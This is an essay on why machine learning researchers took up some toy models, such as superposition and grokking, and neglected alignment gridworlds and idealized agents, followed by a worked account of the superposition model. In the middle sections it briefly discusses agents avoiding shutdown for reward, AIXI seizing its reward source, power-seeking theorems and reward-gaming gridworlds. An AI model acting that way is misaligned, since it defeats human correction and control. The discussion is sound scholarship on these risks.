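# Why machine learning researchers accepted some toy models and not others

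## Toy models, and what it means for a field to accept one

A toy model is a deliberately simplified system, small enough to understand fully, that researchers study to learn what it may show about a more complex one. Physicists, biologists and economists have long relied on them. In machine learning, the complex system is usually a large neural network with billions of adjustable numbers, and researchers use toy models because nobody can follow all those numbers at once.

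Many researchers took up two such toy models. One is a small network that stores more features than it has dimensions, and the other is a small network that learns the general rule for modular arithmetic long after it has memorized its training examples. Far fewer took up most of the toy models from conceptual alignment research, which studies how to make AI systems act as their designers intend, mainly through argument, definitions, thought experiments and idealized agents.

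### A magnet, a planet and a segregated city

The standard example from physics is the Ising model of a magnet. It consists of a lattice of sites, each with a "spin" σ that takes one of two values, +1 (up) or −1 (down). In the simplest version each spin interacts only with its nearest neighbours, always with the same strength J, and the energy of an arrangement is

E = −J Σ σᵢσⱼ,

where the sum runs over neighbouring pairs. With J positive, two neighbours that point the same way lower the energy and two that disagree raise it. Heat works against this order. On a square lattice the result is a sharp change: below a certain temperature most spins line up and the lattice as a whole is magnetic, and above it the magnetization vanishes. A real magnet has a great deal more in it than this. But *Emergence* (2025), a review of how large-scale order arises from simple parts, describes the purpose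 of such models as qualitative. They answer questions about what is possible and which ingredients are enough to produce an effect.

Philosophers of science have asked what people can learn from a model that is false in many respects. In *Understanding (With) Toy Models*, Reutlinger, Hangleiter and Hartmann (2016) characterize a toy model as one that is strongly idealized and refers to a phenomenon in the world, but includes very few of its causes. They then classify toy models by their relation to theory.

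An embedded toy is a model of a well-confirmed theory. One example is a solar system with only the Sun and one planet. Under Newton's laws, the planet's orbit is an ellipse. An astronomer can use the same laws to add the other planets, correct the orbit, and calculate the toy's error.

A stand-alone toy (their word is "autonomous") has no such theory behind it. In the economist Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, agents of two colours start at random places on a grid, and each moves to a nearby empty spot if fewer than about 30 per cent of its neighbours share its colour. After a few rounds the agents are separated into blocks by colour, although they would have preferred a mixed city. There is no confirmed theory of cities from which to work out how this result would change if income and education were included. Reutlinger and colleagues conclude that the Sun-and-planet model explains,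 approximately, how planets actually move, whereas Schelling's explains how segregation could arise without strong prejudice but not whether it arose that way in Chicago. They make this claim about some stand-alone toys, including Schelling's, and allow that others may explain more.

By this standard, machine learning's toy models are not embedded in a confirmed theory. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) are optimistic about finding one, and compare the field's solvable toy models to the Ising model. But they grant that no unified framework explains why or how neural networks learn what they do, and that each current nonlinear toy model captures only part of the process. The idealized agents of alignment research do rest on decision theory, but decision theory describes what an ideal chooser would do and is not a confirmed theory of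 trained networks. So embedding cannot explain why some toy models became popular and others were neglected.

### Networks, training and agents

A neural network is a mathematical function built by connecting many small units called neurons. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (Petersen and Zech, 2024) defines a neuron as a unit that multiplies each input by a number, called a weight, adds the results and a constant, and applies a fixed function, called the activation function, to the sum. Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer's outputs, called its activations, are the inputs to the next layer. The weights and constants are the network's parameters. Most language models are transformers, networks that process a sequence, such as a sentence, by letting each position use information from other positions.

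Nobody sets the parameters by hand. Training starts from random values and a collection of examples with known answers. A loss function measures how far the network's outputs lie from those answers, and gradient descent reduces the loss in small steps. At each step a computer works out, for every parameter w, in which direction the loss L rises, and moves w slightly the other way:

w ← w − η ∂L/∂w,

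where η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. A gradient-trained toy is a toy model whose behaviour comes out of this procedure. Its makers choose the architecture, the data and the task, and then have to look and see what they got.

A low loss on the training examples (the training loss) shows only that the network fits those examples. The test loss, the average loss on examples that the experimenters kept out of training, is more informative. A network that has merely memorized its training examples has a low training loss and a high test loss, which practitioners call overfitting. A common remedy is weight decay, which penalizes large weights. In its simplest form, it shrinks every weight a little at each step, so the update becomes w ← w − η(∂L/∂w + λw), where λ controls how strongly the weights are pulled towards zero.

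Engineers use weight decay on both toy models and large language models. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) includes experiments in which conventional language models made 96 passes over the same billion tokens (words or pieces of words), enough repetition to encourage memorization. Without weight decay, their loss on held-out text was much higher.

Alignment research has drawn more heavily on the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, the study of learning by trial and reward. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) describes an agent that acts in an environment and receives an observation in return. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing the next action. A reward function assigns a number to each action in each situation, and the goal is to find a policy that maximizes the expected sum of those numbers.

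A toy model's agent can learn its policy through training, often by gradient descent on a neural network. An author can instead stipulate that the agent follows the best possible policy. That agent is hand-specified, and whatever it does follows from the author's definitions.

### The cases

The superposition model is a small network, trained by gradient descent, that has to represent more features than it has dimensions. A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, usually as a direction in its activation space. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic published the model in 2022, and it became a common point of reference in mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to use trained networks' weights and activations to work out the algorithms they implement.

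In grokking, a network begins to generalize to unseen data long after it has fitted its training data. The best-known example is a small transformer that learns addition modulo a fixed number, as on a clock face. Researchers at OpenAI first reported the effect. Theorists elsewhere have since regularly used modular arithmetic to test their ideas, as Simon and colleagues note in their survey.

The gridworlds and idealized agents of alignment research are on the other side. A gridworld is a small grid of cells in which an artificial agent moves and collects reward. An idealized agent typically perfectly maximizes a utility function its author has written down.

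Two further cases fall in between. The power-seeking theorems show that in certain environments, the best policy for most reward functions keeps many options open. They concern hand-specified agents and involve no trained network, but a leading machine learning conference still published them. Goal misgeneralization occurs when a trained agent in new situations competently pursues a goal that matched the intended one only during training. Alignment researchers had argued that this could happen, and the wider field took it up after experimenters produced it in trained agents.

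### Two senses of acceptance

When we say a field accepted a toy model, we can mean that researchers outside the group that introduced it came to think it worth studying. We can also mean that they came to treat it as evidence about the large systems it stands for. For about two decades, physicists accepted the Ising model only in the first sense.

Niss (2005), in *Phenomena, Models and Understanding*, reconstructs what physicists thought the Ising model was good for. Wilhelm Lenz and Ernst Ising proposed it in the early 1920s as a realistic picture of a magnet. Physicists dropped it as irrelevant after quantum mechanics replaced the theory it was built on, which shows that a toy model can lose acceptance when the theory behind it changes. They returned to it in the late 1930s because it might prove, by example, that statistical mechanics, the theory of systems with very many particles, could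 produce a sharp transition. They continued to study it for this purpose through the 1950s, but most thought it too unrealistic for closer study of real materials.

That changed in the 1960s. New measurements on argon and oxygen by a Russian group under Voronel' agreed surprisingly well with the Ising model when physicists used it to describe a gas, with each site either occupied or empty. Even then, the model's acceptance varied by subject. In the study of gases it displaced a more realistic rival, the Mayer model, mainly because the Mayer model's mathematics had turned out to be too hard. It did not displace the more realistic Heisenberg model in magnetism, the subject for which Lenz and Ising had devised it.

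Later accounts can confuse the order of such events. *Emergence* gives the proof by example as the reason for introducing the Ising model, but on Niss's reading of the original papers, the model acquired that purpose more than a decade later. The timing of each sign of acceptance also matters in the machine learning cases.

The signs that a toy model has become a subject of study are fairly easy to find. Researchers with no tie to its makers cite it and publish conference papers about it, prize committees honour it, and researchers in other disciplines borrow it. The signs that researchers treat it as evidence about large models are different. They test a prediction derived from it in a large network, build a tool for large networks because of what it led them to expect, or cite it in a paper about a large model as a reason for believing something rather than only as background.

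In *Position*, a paper at the machine learning conference ICML, Diaz-Rodriguez (2026) proposes a strict version of this second test. Under it, an idea from a simplified setting deserves weight if it predicts a pattern that should appear in modern models and the conditions under which the pattern should fade. One of the paper's examples starts from a proof that gradient descent pushes a simple linear classifier towards the boundary that leaves the widest possible margin between two classes of data. If the idea carries over, the margin in a deep network should keep growing after the network already gets every training example right, and Lyu and Li found that growth in image classifiers in 2020. Diaz-Rodriguez offers the test as a reform, though, and complains that reviewers often mistake scale and complexity for depth, so one cannot assume that the field already judges toy models this way.

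Several of the signs are also ambiguous. Niss counts more than 2,500 papers since 1945 that cite either Ising's original article or Lars Onsager's 1944 solution of the two-dimensional case, but the count alone doesn't establish how many of their authors thought the model resembled anything real. To find out, Niss had to look in research papers, reviews and textbooks for what physicists said the model was for. Awards are ambiguous in the same way, because a committee may honour a paper for its elegance.

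Borrowing by other disciplines is perhaps the weakest of these kinds of evidence. *The Fate of Ernst Ising and the Fate of his Model* (2017) follows the Ising model into protein folding and the dynamics of neural networks, and attributes much of its success to its units having just two states. Many things have two states, so a model that fits them all is useful and worth studying, but that wide fit is a poor reason to believe what the model implies about magnets.

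### Few cases, with known outcomes

Any comparison between popular and neglected toy models is weak mainly because there are few cases and whoever picks them already knows how each one turned out. The superposition and grokking models, for example, are both trained by gradient descent, both run on modest hardware, and both came from well-known laboratories. If these properties always occur together, researchers cannot tell from these two successes which of them mattered.

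A worse problem is that the sample leaves out the gradient-trained toy models that nobody adopted. There are presumably many, since a small network takes little compute to train and is easy to write about. If most gradient-trained toy models also failed to be adopted, then gradient training is at best a small part of the explanation.

The literature on toy models in physics suffers from the same bias. *Emergence* defends toys by citing historical experience, but its examples, including the models of Ising, Schelling and Hopfield, are ones that lasted. Its remark that good toy models have proved more useful than people first expected is nearly true by definition, because a toy is judged good largely by its usefulness. The review also gives a reason not to dismiss a toy too early. Neuroscientists resisted John Hopfield's network model of memory when he first proposed it, and he later shared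 a Nobel Prize for that work. Some of the alignment toys may likewise need more time to be accepted.

The intermediate cases reduce this weakness, though nothing removes it. An explanation that fits the two famous toys can still fail on the power-seeking theorems, which involved no training, or on goal misgeneralization, which began as an argument within alignment research. Dates also help, because if a toy was popular before anyone confirmed its predictions in a large model, the confirmation cannot have made it popular.

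## Four explanations of why some toy models were accepted

The four explanations below can be true together. For instance, researchers might take up a toy model because it surprised them and come to believe it only later, when its predictions came true. To tell how much each explanation contributes, one has to derive a testable prediction from it.

### Confirmed predictions

The explanation most flattering to machine learning researchers is that they accept a toy model when its implications hold in larger networks. In describing this ideal, Simon and colleagues ask that a theory of deep learning make "falsifiable quantitative predictions" and that experiments unambiguously verify every major development in it.

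One of their examples is the deep linear network. Its maker removes the activation functions, so that the network only multiplies its input x by one matrix of weights after another:

f(x) = W_L ⋯ W₂W₁x.

A deep linear network can compute only what a single matrix could, because a product of matrices is a matrix. Its training is still complicated because the output depends on products of the weights. In 2014 Saxe and colleagues derived an exact mathematical description of this training for suitable data and starting weights. They found that the network learns the components of its task one after another, strongest first. Ordinary networks often behave similarly, learning simple functions before complicated ones.

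A second example has been more useful to engineers. Theorists studied networks with infinitely many neurons in each layer and worked out how to scale the starting weights and the learning rate so that a network keeps learning features as it gets wider. If they were right, the best learning rate should hardly change with width. Yang and colleagues showed in 2022 that this holds in transformers, so an engineer can tune a small network and reuse the settings on a large one.

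But Simon and colleagues also value solvable models as sources of intuition, because they reveal "phenomena and mechanisms to look for" in realistic networks. A toy model can do that before anyone has confirmed its predictions. The explanation is therefore only worth testing in a strict form that compares dates. If confirmation drives acceptance, uptake should rise after someone finds the predicted effect in a larger model, and it should stay low where nobody does. If a toy model was widely adopted before then, a defender could reply that researchers adopt toy models whose predictions they could test. That may well be true, but it is a different explanation, because it doesn't require any prediction to succeed.

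Finding the same effect in a large model may not be enough to confirm a toy model. In *When I say "toy models", what do I mean?*, the physicist Ziming Liu (2026), who has worked on grokking, discusses the common criticism that what works in a toy may fail in a real model, or may work there for entirely different reasons. Liu recommends building a series of intermediate cases and changing one thing at a time. In one project, an image-generating model behaved oddly when trained on a standard collection of small photographs. A student reproduced the odd behaviour in a very small network with two-dimensional data, but could not tell whether the cause was the same. Liu advised keeping the large network and cutting the data to ten images, one for each category in the collection. If the behaviour changes somewhere between the toy and the real model, the experimenter has a good idea of where to look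 for the reason.

### Shared training methods

Liu's method works because the toy and the real model both consist of a network and some data, and an experimenter can gradually enlarge the toy's network or its data. An agent defined as a perfect utility maximizer has no weights or training data to enlarge. This suggests another explanation of the difference in uptake, which is that small trained networks, unlike ideal maximizers, are the same kind of thing as large language models.

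Philosophers of science have made a similar argument about economics. *Experiments versus models* (Morgan, 2005) compares laboratory experiments, in which real people trade or bargain under artificial rules, with mathematical models of people. Morgan argues that experiments give economists better grounds than models do for conclusions about the world, because the experiment and the economy are made of the same "materials", people. Morgan borrows the idea from the philosopher Rom Harré, who described a laboratory colony of fruit flies as a domesticated version of a natural system. Some machine learning researchers speak of their toys in the same way. In Quanta Magazine's *How Do Machines ‘Grok’ Data?* (2024), Eric Michaud, then at MIT, called the grokking set-up a good "model organism" for deep learning.

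Critics within alignment research have made the other half of the argument, which is about ideal agents. They accept that every toy model is inaccurate, but they object that ideal agents model something other than intelligence. One example is AIXI, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's definition of an agent that maximizes reward with unlimited computing power. It works by brute-force search on a scale that no physical computer could manage, and the critics deny that this is intelligence, even if the two look the same in the infinite limit. Similarly, the best possible policy for a small environment is a list of the right action for every situation, which an agent could follow without any skill. The critics compare both to a machine imagined by the philosopher Ned Block, which few people would study to learn how intelligence works, since it holds a conversation by looking up a stored reply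 to anything a person might type.

Defenders of ideal agents answer that physicists often start with a spherical cow and then add the differences that matter. They also argue that a theorem about perfect agents can rule out some behavior. We can safely predict that a chess champion will not allow checkmate in two moves, even if we don't know how the champion will open. Likewise, if people can work out that an agent would collect more reward by avoiding shutdown, a very capable agent can presumably work it out too. The critics reply that this assumes the agent is trying to collect reward. Gradient descent may give a network goals quite unlike its reward function, or may not produce anything that resembles long-range planning. Alexander Turner, who had defended ideal agents, later sided with the critics.

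If shared training methods explain acceptance, we would expect outside researchers to adopt toy models trained by gradient descent, whatever their makers' motives, and to ignore agents specified by hand. They would adopt goal misgeneralization, even though alignment researchers raised it, and gridworlds, because anyone can train an ordinary reinforcement learning agent in one. They would not adopt the power-seeking theorems. The theorems' publication at a leading conference is some evidence against this explanation, although one conference paper is weak evidence of wider adoption.

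Training by gradient descent does not guarantee that a toy model resembles a large model in the ways that matter. Very wide networks with one conventional choice of starting weights also learn by gradient descent, but their internal features barely change, so Simon and colleagues suggest that theorists study a different limit. The data can also be unrepresentative. Mikhail Belkin, who studies the theory of neural networks, told Quanta Magazine that modular arithmetic is "a drop in the ocean" compared with all the tasks that today's networks perform. Some philosophers hold that two systems need to be alike in the relevant respects, whether or not they are made of the same material.

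### Community norms

Researchers have to decide what to read before they know whether it is right, so they rely on cues such as who wrote a paper, where it appeared, whether its terms are familiar and whether they could build on it in a few weeks with the equipment they have. The superposition and grokking models did well on all of these, whereas much conceptual alignment research appeared on web forums in the vocabulary of decision theory and philosophy. These cues alone may explain why researchers accepted the two models.

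*What AI safety materials do ML researchers find compelling?* (Gates and Burns, 2022) provides some direct evidence about what machine learning researchers like to read. Gates and Burns sent introductory readings on AI safety to randomly selected authors from three leading conferences. The 28 who took part rated each reading from 1 to 7 on how much they liked it, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was. They preferred technical pieces by machine learning researchers for a machine learning audience. Their favourite was a series of posts by Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher. Their least favourite was Joe Carlsmith's more philosophical case for concern about AI, which was popular among people already worried about AI. In written comments, some asked for empirical evidence and for the views of AI researchers, and complained of speculation.

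These answers fit the norms explanation, but they also fit the other explanations, since a reader who asks for empirical evidence may simply want it. The readings also made different claims. As one commenter on the survey pointed out, Steinhardt's posts barely mention alignment and do not explicitly claim that AI could end humanity, so they gave readers less to disagree with. A talk by Vael Gates, one of the survey's authors, came close behind Steinhardt's posts, which does not fit the norms explanation well because Gates is not an AI researcher.

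Norms can also work against toy models of every kind. Simon and colleagues warn newcomers that the conference system tends to reward technical complexity and undervalue simplicity. But that tendency should have hurt the superposition and grokking models too. A norm can explain the difference only if it favours some toy models over others, as the expectation that researchers write working code would. *Unbounded analysis*, an article written from the standpoint of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit known for conceptual alignment research, lists writing code among the standard virtues of computer science. It adds that computer scientists sometimes suspect that people who analyse programs nobody could run are unwilling or unable to do real programming.

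Nate Soares of MIRI blames a larger change in the field's aims. He argues in *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* (2023) that AI researchers once sought a theory of cognition, but most now build enormous networks without trying to understand minds. If so, they neglected the conceptual toys because they had stopped asking the question those toys addressed. Soares makes a partial exception for mechanistic interpretability, where both popular toys found much of their audience. A commenter replied that when there were no working systems to study, people judged a theory mostly by the status of whoever proposed it. Each accuses the other side of following norms, without offering data.

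The norms explanation predicts that the same idea will fare differently when its wording or its authors change. The obvious experiment is to show people identical papers under different authors' names. Another commenter suggested this to Gates and Burns, but Gates replied that they probably lacked the time, money and access to researchers. That leaves historical cases, which are harder to interpret. When experimenters produced goal misgeneralization in trained agents, the idea gained new evidence as well as new wording, so either could explain its later success. The power-seeking theorems are a better test because they restated an older alignment argument in the standard mathematics of reinforcement learning without involving a trained network, although they also added a proof that the informal argument lacked.

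### Capacity to surprise

Researchers at OpenAI discovered grokking by accident. They were training a small transformer to add numbers modulo 97, and it had memorized its training examples without learning to answer new ones. Practitioners normally stop training at that point. According to Quanta Magazine, the team member running the experiment went on vacation and forgot to stop it, and by the time the others looked, the network was answering unseen questions correctly. At a 2022 conference, the team's leader, Alethea Power, attributed the discovery to forgetfulness.

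No one had built the network to show this result. According to the surprise explanation, other researchers wanted to work on it for that reason, because the result needed an explanation that its discoverers had not given. By contrast, many toy models from alignment research illustrated a conclusion that their makers had already reached by argument. Readers who already accepted the argument had little left to learn from the model, and the rest had no reason to be persuaded by it.

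According to Morgan, a mathematical model can surprise its author, but the author can always trace the result back to the assumptions. An experiment can also confound, which for Morgan means producing something that existing theory cannot explain. In 1948 the economist Edward Chamberlin gave participants cards that set the prices at which they could buy or sell, and let them bargain. Standard theory predicted that they would settle at the price where supply equals demand. They traded more than predicted, at a lower average price, and Chamberlin came to doubt that markets even tend towards that equilibrium. He could learn this only because the rules left the participants some freedom. If a modeller builds enough of the expected behaviour into a model, the model is bound to confirm it, a danger that Morgan, following the economist Marcel Boumans, calls "built-in justification".

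A network in training has a comparable freedom, since its makers do not choose its weights. That makes surprise and shared training methods hard to separate as explanations. But surprise does not require training. In *The Value of Surprise in Science*, French and Murphy (2021) reply to Morgan that derivations and thought experiments can also upset expectations productively. Galileo imagined tying a light ball to a heavy one and dropping them together. On Aristotle's theory, the pair should fall faster than the heavy ball alone, because it weighs more, and also slower, because the light ball holds the heavy one back. Galileo needed no new data to show that something was wrong. A hand-specified agent could in principle expose a careless assumption about AI in the same way.

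Training an agent does not guarantee a surprising result either. For example, the AI laboratory DeepMind (2017) announced nine gridworlds for measuring safe behaviour. In each, the agent learns to maximize a reward function, while a second function, hidden from the agent, scores what the designers want. Where the two functions differ, a reader can guess from the description alone that the agent will earn a high reward but a low hidden score. In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) grant that such a set-up may look unfair to the agent, and explain that they wanted to show how a badly specified reward typically leads to trouble when an agent maximizes it without restriction.

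The surprise explanation predicts that toy models with unsurprising results spread little. Gridworlds are a good test of this because they have most of the other advantages. They take little compute, they came from a famous laboratory, they use ordinary reinforcement learning vocabulary, and researchers can train real agents in them. If they spread widely, surprise matters less than it seems to. Surprise is hard to judge fairly in hindsight, because people tend to remember famous results as shocking and ignored ones as obvious. What people wrote before or soon after an experiment is better evidence than what they recall years later.

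### Toys built to state a problem

Conceptual researchers reply that they built their toys to state a problem clearly, not to predict the behaviour of current networks. *Unbounded analysis* defends this approach with the history of computer chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe correctly argued that a supposed chess-playing automaton must have a person hidden inside. But he also argued that no machine could ever play chess, because chess moves do not follow necessarily from one another as the steps of a calculation do. In 1950 the mathematician Claude Shannon described a program that would play perfectly by searching every possible continuation of the game. No computer could run it, and 47 years passed before a machine won a match against the world champion. Still, Shannon understood better than Poe what work a chess program has to do. *Unbounded analysis* argues that someone who cannot solve a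 problem even with unlimited computing power is confused about what the problem is.

The article gives three more reasons for working this way. First, a precise definition keeps people from evading criticism. Once critics noticed that AIXI would take over the source of its rewards, its defenders could not claim to have meant something else. Second, more capable agents may come closer to the ideal, much as strong chess programs lost the odd habits of early ones and now simply seem to play good moves. Third, current AI systems may be poorly suited to demonstrating problems that would arise only in far more advanced ones.

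It acknowledges that people who cannot run their program will miss errors that running it would expose, and that they may simplify away the very thing that puzzled them. Its example is an agent that designs its own successor and wants the successor to keep its goals. Assuming that the agent can check the successor by simulating it exactly removes the interesting problem, because an agent has to be larger than anything it simulates exactly, so every successor would have to be weaker than its designer. The researchers therefore required the agent to approve its successor without knowing exactly what the successor will do. They worked on this problem on paper for about nine years before anyone tried to build a version that runs.

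This argument defends the toys well as a way to think, but it defends less well the claim that they need no confirmation. The expectation that advanced agents will come closer to the ideal is a prediction, and current systems can test it only in part. The argument also doesn't explain why outsiders stayed away, since computer scientists embraced Shannon's perfect chess player, which was as impossible to run as AIXI. They had advantages that alignment researchers lack, because everyone agreed on what it means to win at chess, and Shannon went straight on to describe cruder programs that a real computer might run. Conceptual researchers propose a different standard, which is whether outsiders adopted the problem as stated. That is acceptance as a subject of study, and we can check the cases for it too.

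| Explanation | Prediction | Case that tests it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed predictions | Uptake rises after someone confirms the toy's predictions in a larger model | The superposition model | Wide uptake before the first confirmation |
| Shared training methods | Outsiders accept gradient-trained toys whatever their motive, and ignore hand-specified agents | The power-seeking theorems; goal misgeneralization | Lasting uptake of the theorems, or neglect of goal misgeneralization after experimenters trained agents that showed it |
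| Community norms | The same idea fares differently when its wording or authors change | The power-seeking theorems, compared with the informal argument they restate | A similar reception for both versions |
| Capacity to surprise | Toys with an outcome that is obvious from the description spread little | Gridworlds | Wide uptake of gridworlds outside alignment research |

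## The superposition model: how a small network stores more features than it has dimensions

Researchers who look inside a trained network would like each neuron to stand for one thing. Some neurons do, such as those that respond only to curves in networks that classify photographs. Many others, called polysemantic neurons, respond to several unrelated things, and neurons with one clear meaning seem to be rare in large language models. Polysemantic neurons make a network hard to interpret because when one fires, an observer cannot tell from that neuron alone which of its meanings applies.

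One proposed explanation was superposition. A space with n dimensions can have only n directions at right angles to each other, but the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with n. A network might therefore store far more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction and allowing some overlap. Each neuron would then help represent many features and look polysemantic.

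Interpretability researchers had discussed this idea before 2022, but it was hard to check in a real network because nobody knows what the true features are. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) avoided this problem by inventing the features themselves. Much of their interest came from AI safety. They argued that being able to list every feature in a network would bring someone closer to showing that it will never deceive or manipulate people. The same worries motivated the neglected toy models of alignment research, so motive alone cannot explain the difference in uptake.

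### The network and its loss

The input x is a list of n numbers, one for each feature. Each number is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. Elhage and colleagues chose sparse features because most real features are rare. For instance, most words in a text do not refer to Martin Luther King. Each feature also has an importance, Iᵢ, since some features help a network more than others.

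The network compresses these n numbers into m hidden numbers, with m smaller than n, and then reconstructs the originals:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b).

The weights W form a table with one column for each feature. Column Wᵢ is that feature's direction in the hidden space, so h is the sum of the active features' directions, each multiplied by the feature's strength. Multiplying by Wᵀ, the same table turned on its side, measures how far h points along each direction. The network then adds a constant bᵢ, called the bias, to each result, and the activation function ReLU replaces anything negative with zero. Gradient descent adjusts W and b to reduce the loss

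L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²,

which is the squared error, weighted by importance and summed over the training examples.

Without ReLU, this network would never show superposition. In a slightly simplified setting, the loss of the linear version behaves like

Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ(Wⱼ·Wᵢ)².

The first sum shrinks as the network represents more features, each with a direction of length 1. The second sum is the interference. Wⱼ·Wᵢ is the dot product of two directions, which is zero if they are at right angles, positive if they point in similar directions and negative if they point in opposing directions. The formula squares it, so overlap of either sign adds to the loss. Representing more than m features never lowers the total loss, so the linear network keeps the m most important features and drops the rest.

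With ReLU, the loss from inputs in which a single feature is active at full strength becomes

Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − ReLU(‖Wᵢ‖² + bᵢ))² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ ReLU(Wⱼ·Wᵢ + bⱼ)².

Negative overlap adds nothing to the loss, because ReLU turns it into zero, which is the correct output for an absent feature. A negative bias lets ReLU remove small positive overlaps too. When features are very sparse, almost every input with any active features has only one, so the loss on single-feature inputs matters most.

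### Five features in two dimensions

Suppose there are five equally important features and two hidden dimensions. Point the five directions at the corners of a regular pentagon, 72 degrees apart. The cosine of the angle between a direction and itself is 1. Between neighbours it is 0.309, and between corners that are not neighbours it is −0.809. Give every direction a squared length of 1.447 and every feature a bias of −0.447. If one feature is active at strength 1, the outputs are:

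- for the feature itself, 1.447 × 1 − 0.447 = 1;
- for each of its two neighbours, 1.447 × 0.309 − 0.447 = 0;
- for each of the other two, ReLU(1.447 × (−0.809) − 0.447) = ReLU(−1.618) = 0.

The network has recovered all five numbers exactly from two. The active feature's own output is correct because its squared length equals 1 − b. (The paper prints a different rule, ‖Wᵢ‖ = 1/(1 − bᵢ), but under that rule a negative bias would make the directions shorter, and they need to be longer.) The recovery is exact only at full strength. A lone feature at strength 0.5 is output as 1.447 × 0.5 − 0.447 = 0.276, so training on all strengths between 0 and 1 involves a tradeoff between accuracy at full strength and accuracy at lower strengths.

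The error is larger when two features are active. If two neighbours are both active at strength 1, each comes out at 1.447 × (1 + 0.309) − 0.447 = 1.447, about 45% too high. If the two are not neighbours, each gets 1.447 × (1 − 0.809) − 0.447 = −0.171, which ReLU sets to zero, so both are lost. The inactive feature between them comes out at 0.447 instead of zero. The total squared error is 0.4 for neighbours and 2.2 for non-neighbours.

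The pentagon is therefore a good arrangement only if features rarely occur together. If each feature is active with probability p, a given pair is active together with probability p², while dropping a feature causes an error with probability of about p. When p falls from 1/10 to 1/100, errors from dropping a feature become ten times rarer, but collisions between two active features become a hundred times rarer.

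The table compares the pentagon with two simpler arrangements. In the first, the network represents two features at right angles and drops the other three, always outputting their average value. In the second, it represents four features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions, and drops the fifth. Each entry is the expected total squared error when every feature is either absent or at strength 1.

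| Chance that a feature is active | Two separate features, three dropped | Two opposite pairs, one dropped | Pentagon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 1.51 |
| 1/5 | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.38 |
| 1/10 | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| 1/20 | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.03 |

As features become rarer, the best arrangement changes from separate directions to opposite pairs and then to a pentagon. Elhage and colleagues saw the same sequence when they trained networks on five features of unequal importance. With no sparsity, the two most important features each had their own dimension. At 80 per cent sparsity, the four most important formed opposite pairs, and at 90 per cent, all five formed a pentagon.

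### Dropping a feature, sharing a dimension or dedicating one

Elhage and colleagues studied this choice in isolation by giving a network two features and a single hidden dimension. The weights W = [1, 0] keep the first feature and drop the second, and W = [0, 1] does the opposite. The weights W = [1, −1] store both features in opposite directions, but the features cancel when both are active. The researchers varied the sparsity and the second feature's importance, which ranged from a tenth of the first's to ten times as much, and trained ten networks at each setting. As these values changed, the learned solution shifted sharply from one of the three to another, much as a calculation of each solution's loss predicted.

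Suppose again that features are either absent or at strength 1, and let the first feature have importance 1 and the second importance I. Dropping the second gives a loss of I·p(1 − p), dropping the first gives p(1 − p), and storing both gives (1 + I)p². For two equally important features, sharing the dimension gives the lowest loss whenever p is below 1/3. If the second feature is only a tenth as important, p has to be below 1/12, because storing the minor feature gains little and adds error to the major one. If the second is ten times as important, the threshold is again 1/12, but above it the network should drop the first feature and give the dimension to the second. Each loss changes smoothly with p, but the best solution changes suddenly where two loss curves cross. Elhage and colleagues call this a phase change, by analogy with the freezing of water.

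"Toy Models of Superposition" includes invited comments from outside researchers. Tom McGrath of DeepMind reproduced the result and solved the two-feature case exactly for a model without biases. He found an additional solution, in which both features point the same way, that occurs when both are common and important. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, also reproduced the paper's diagrams, but found that they looked quite different with other activation functions.

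Networks trained on many features change more smoothly as they widen. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent Phases of Superposition*, trained the same kind of network on 10,000 equally important features, with about 50 active at a time. In narrow networks, some features had a clear direction and others had almost none, although the features were statistically identical. As the network widened, the share of features with a clear direction rose continuously to 100%. The width needed to reach 100% grows roughly in proportion to the number of features active at once and depends only weakly on the total number. Beyond that width, the loss falls in inverse proportion to width, which makes the toy model relevant to scaling laws, the regular relations between a model's size and its loss.

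### Triangles, pentagons and tetrahedra

In another experiment, Elhage and colleagues trained networks with 400 equally important features and 30 hidden dimensions. They expected the number of dimensions per feature to fall smoothly as they raised the sparsity. Instead it stayed near 1 and then near 1/2 over wide ranges. To find out why, they defined the dimensionality of a single feature as

Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ(Ŵᵢ·Wⱼ)²,

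where Ŵᵢ is the feature's direction scaled to length 1, and the sum includes the feature itself. The numerator measures how strongly the network represents the feature, and the denominator measures how many features share its direction. A feature at right angles to all others has D = 1. In an opposite pair, each has D = 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2. In the pentagon the lengths cancel and

D = 1/(1 + 2 × 0.309² + 2 × 0.809²) = 1/2.5 = 2/5,

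so the five features together use up exactly the two dimensions available.

The dimensionalities of the 400 features fell into clusters at a few fractions, and each fraction matched a polytope, the general term for shapes such as polygons and polyhedra:

| Arrangement | Features | Dimensions | Dimensionality of each feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 |
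| Opposite pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 |
| Square antiprism (a cube with one face twisted) | 8 | 3 | 3/8 |

Several of these shapes also solve the Thomson problem, which is to find how electric charges that repel each other would arrange themselves on a sphere. They do so because, when the biases are zero and all represented features have length 1, minimizing the interference is a version of that problem with an unusual force. Small shapes appear even in 30 dimensions because the features split into groups. Each group has a few dimensions of its own, at right angles to the rest, so features in different groups do not interfere.

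Unequal features distort the shapes. When the experimenters made one feature of a pentagon rarer, the other four moved towards it. Once it was about 2.5 times rarer than the others, those four formed two opposite pairs and the rare feature was left out. Features that always occur together tended to be at right angles, where they cannot interfere, while features that never occur together tended to be opposite each other.

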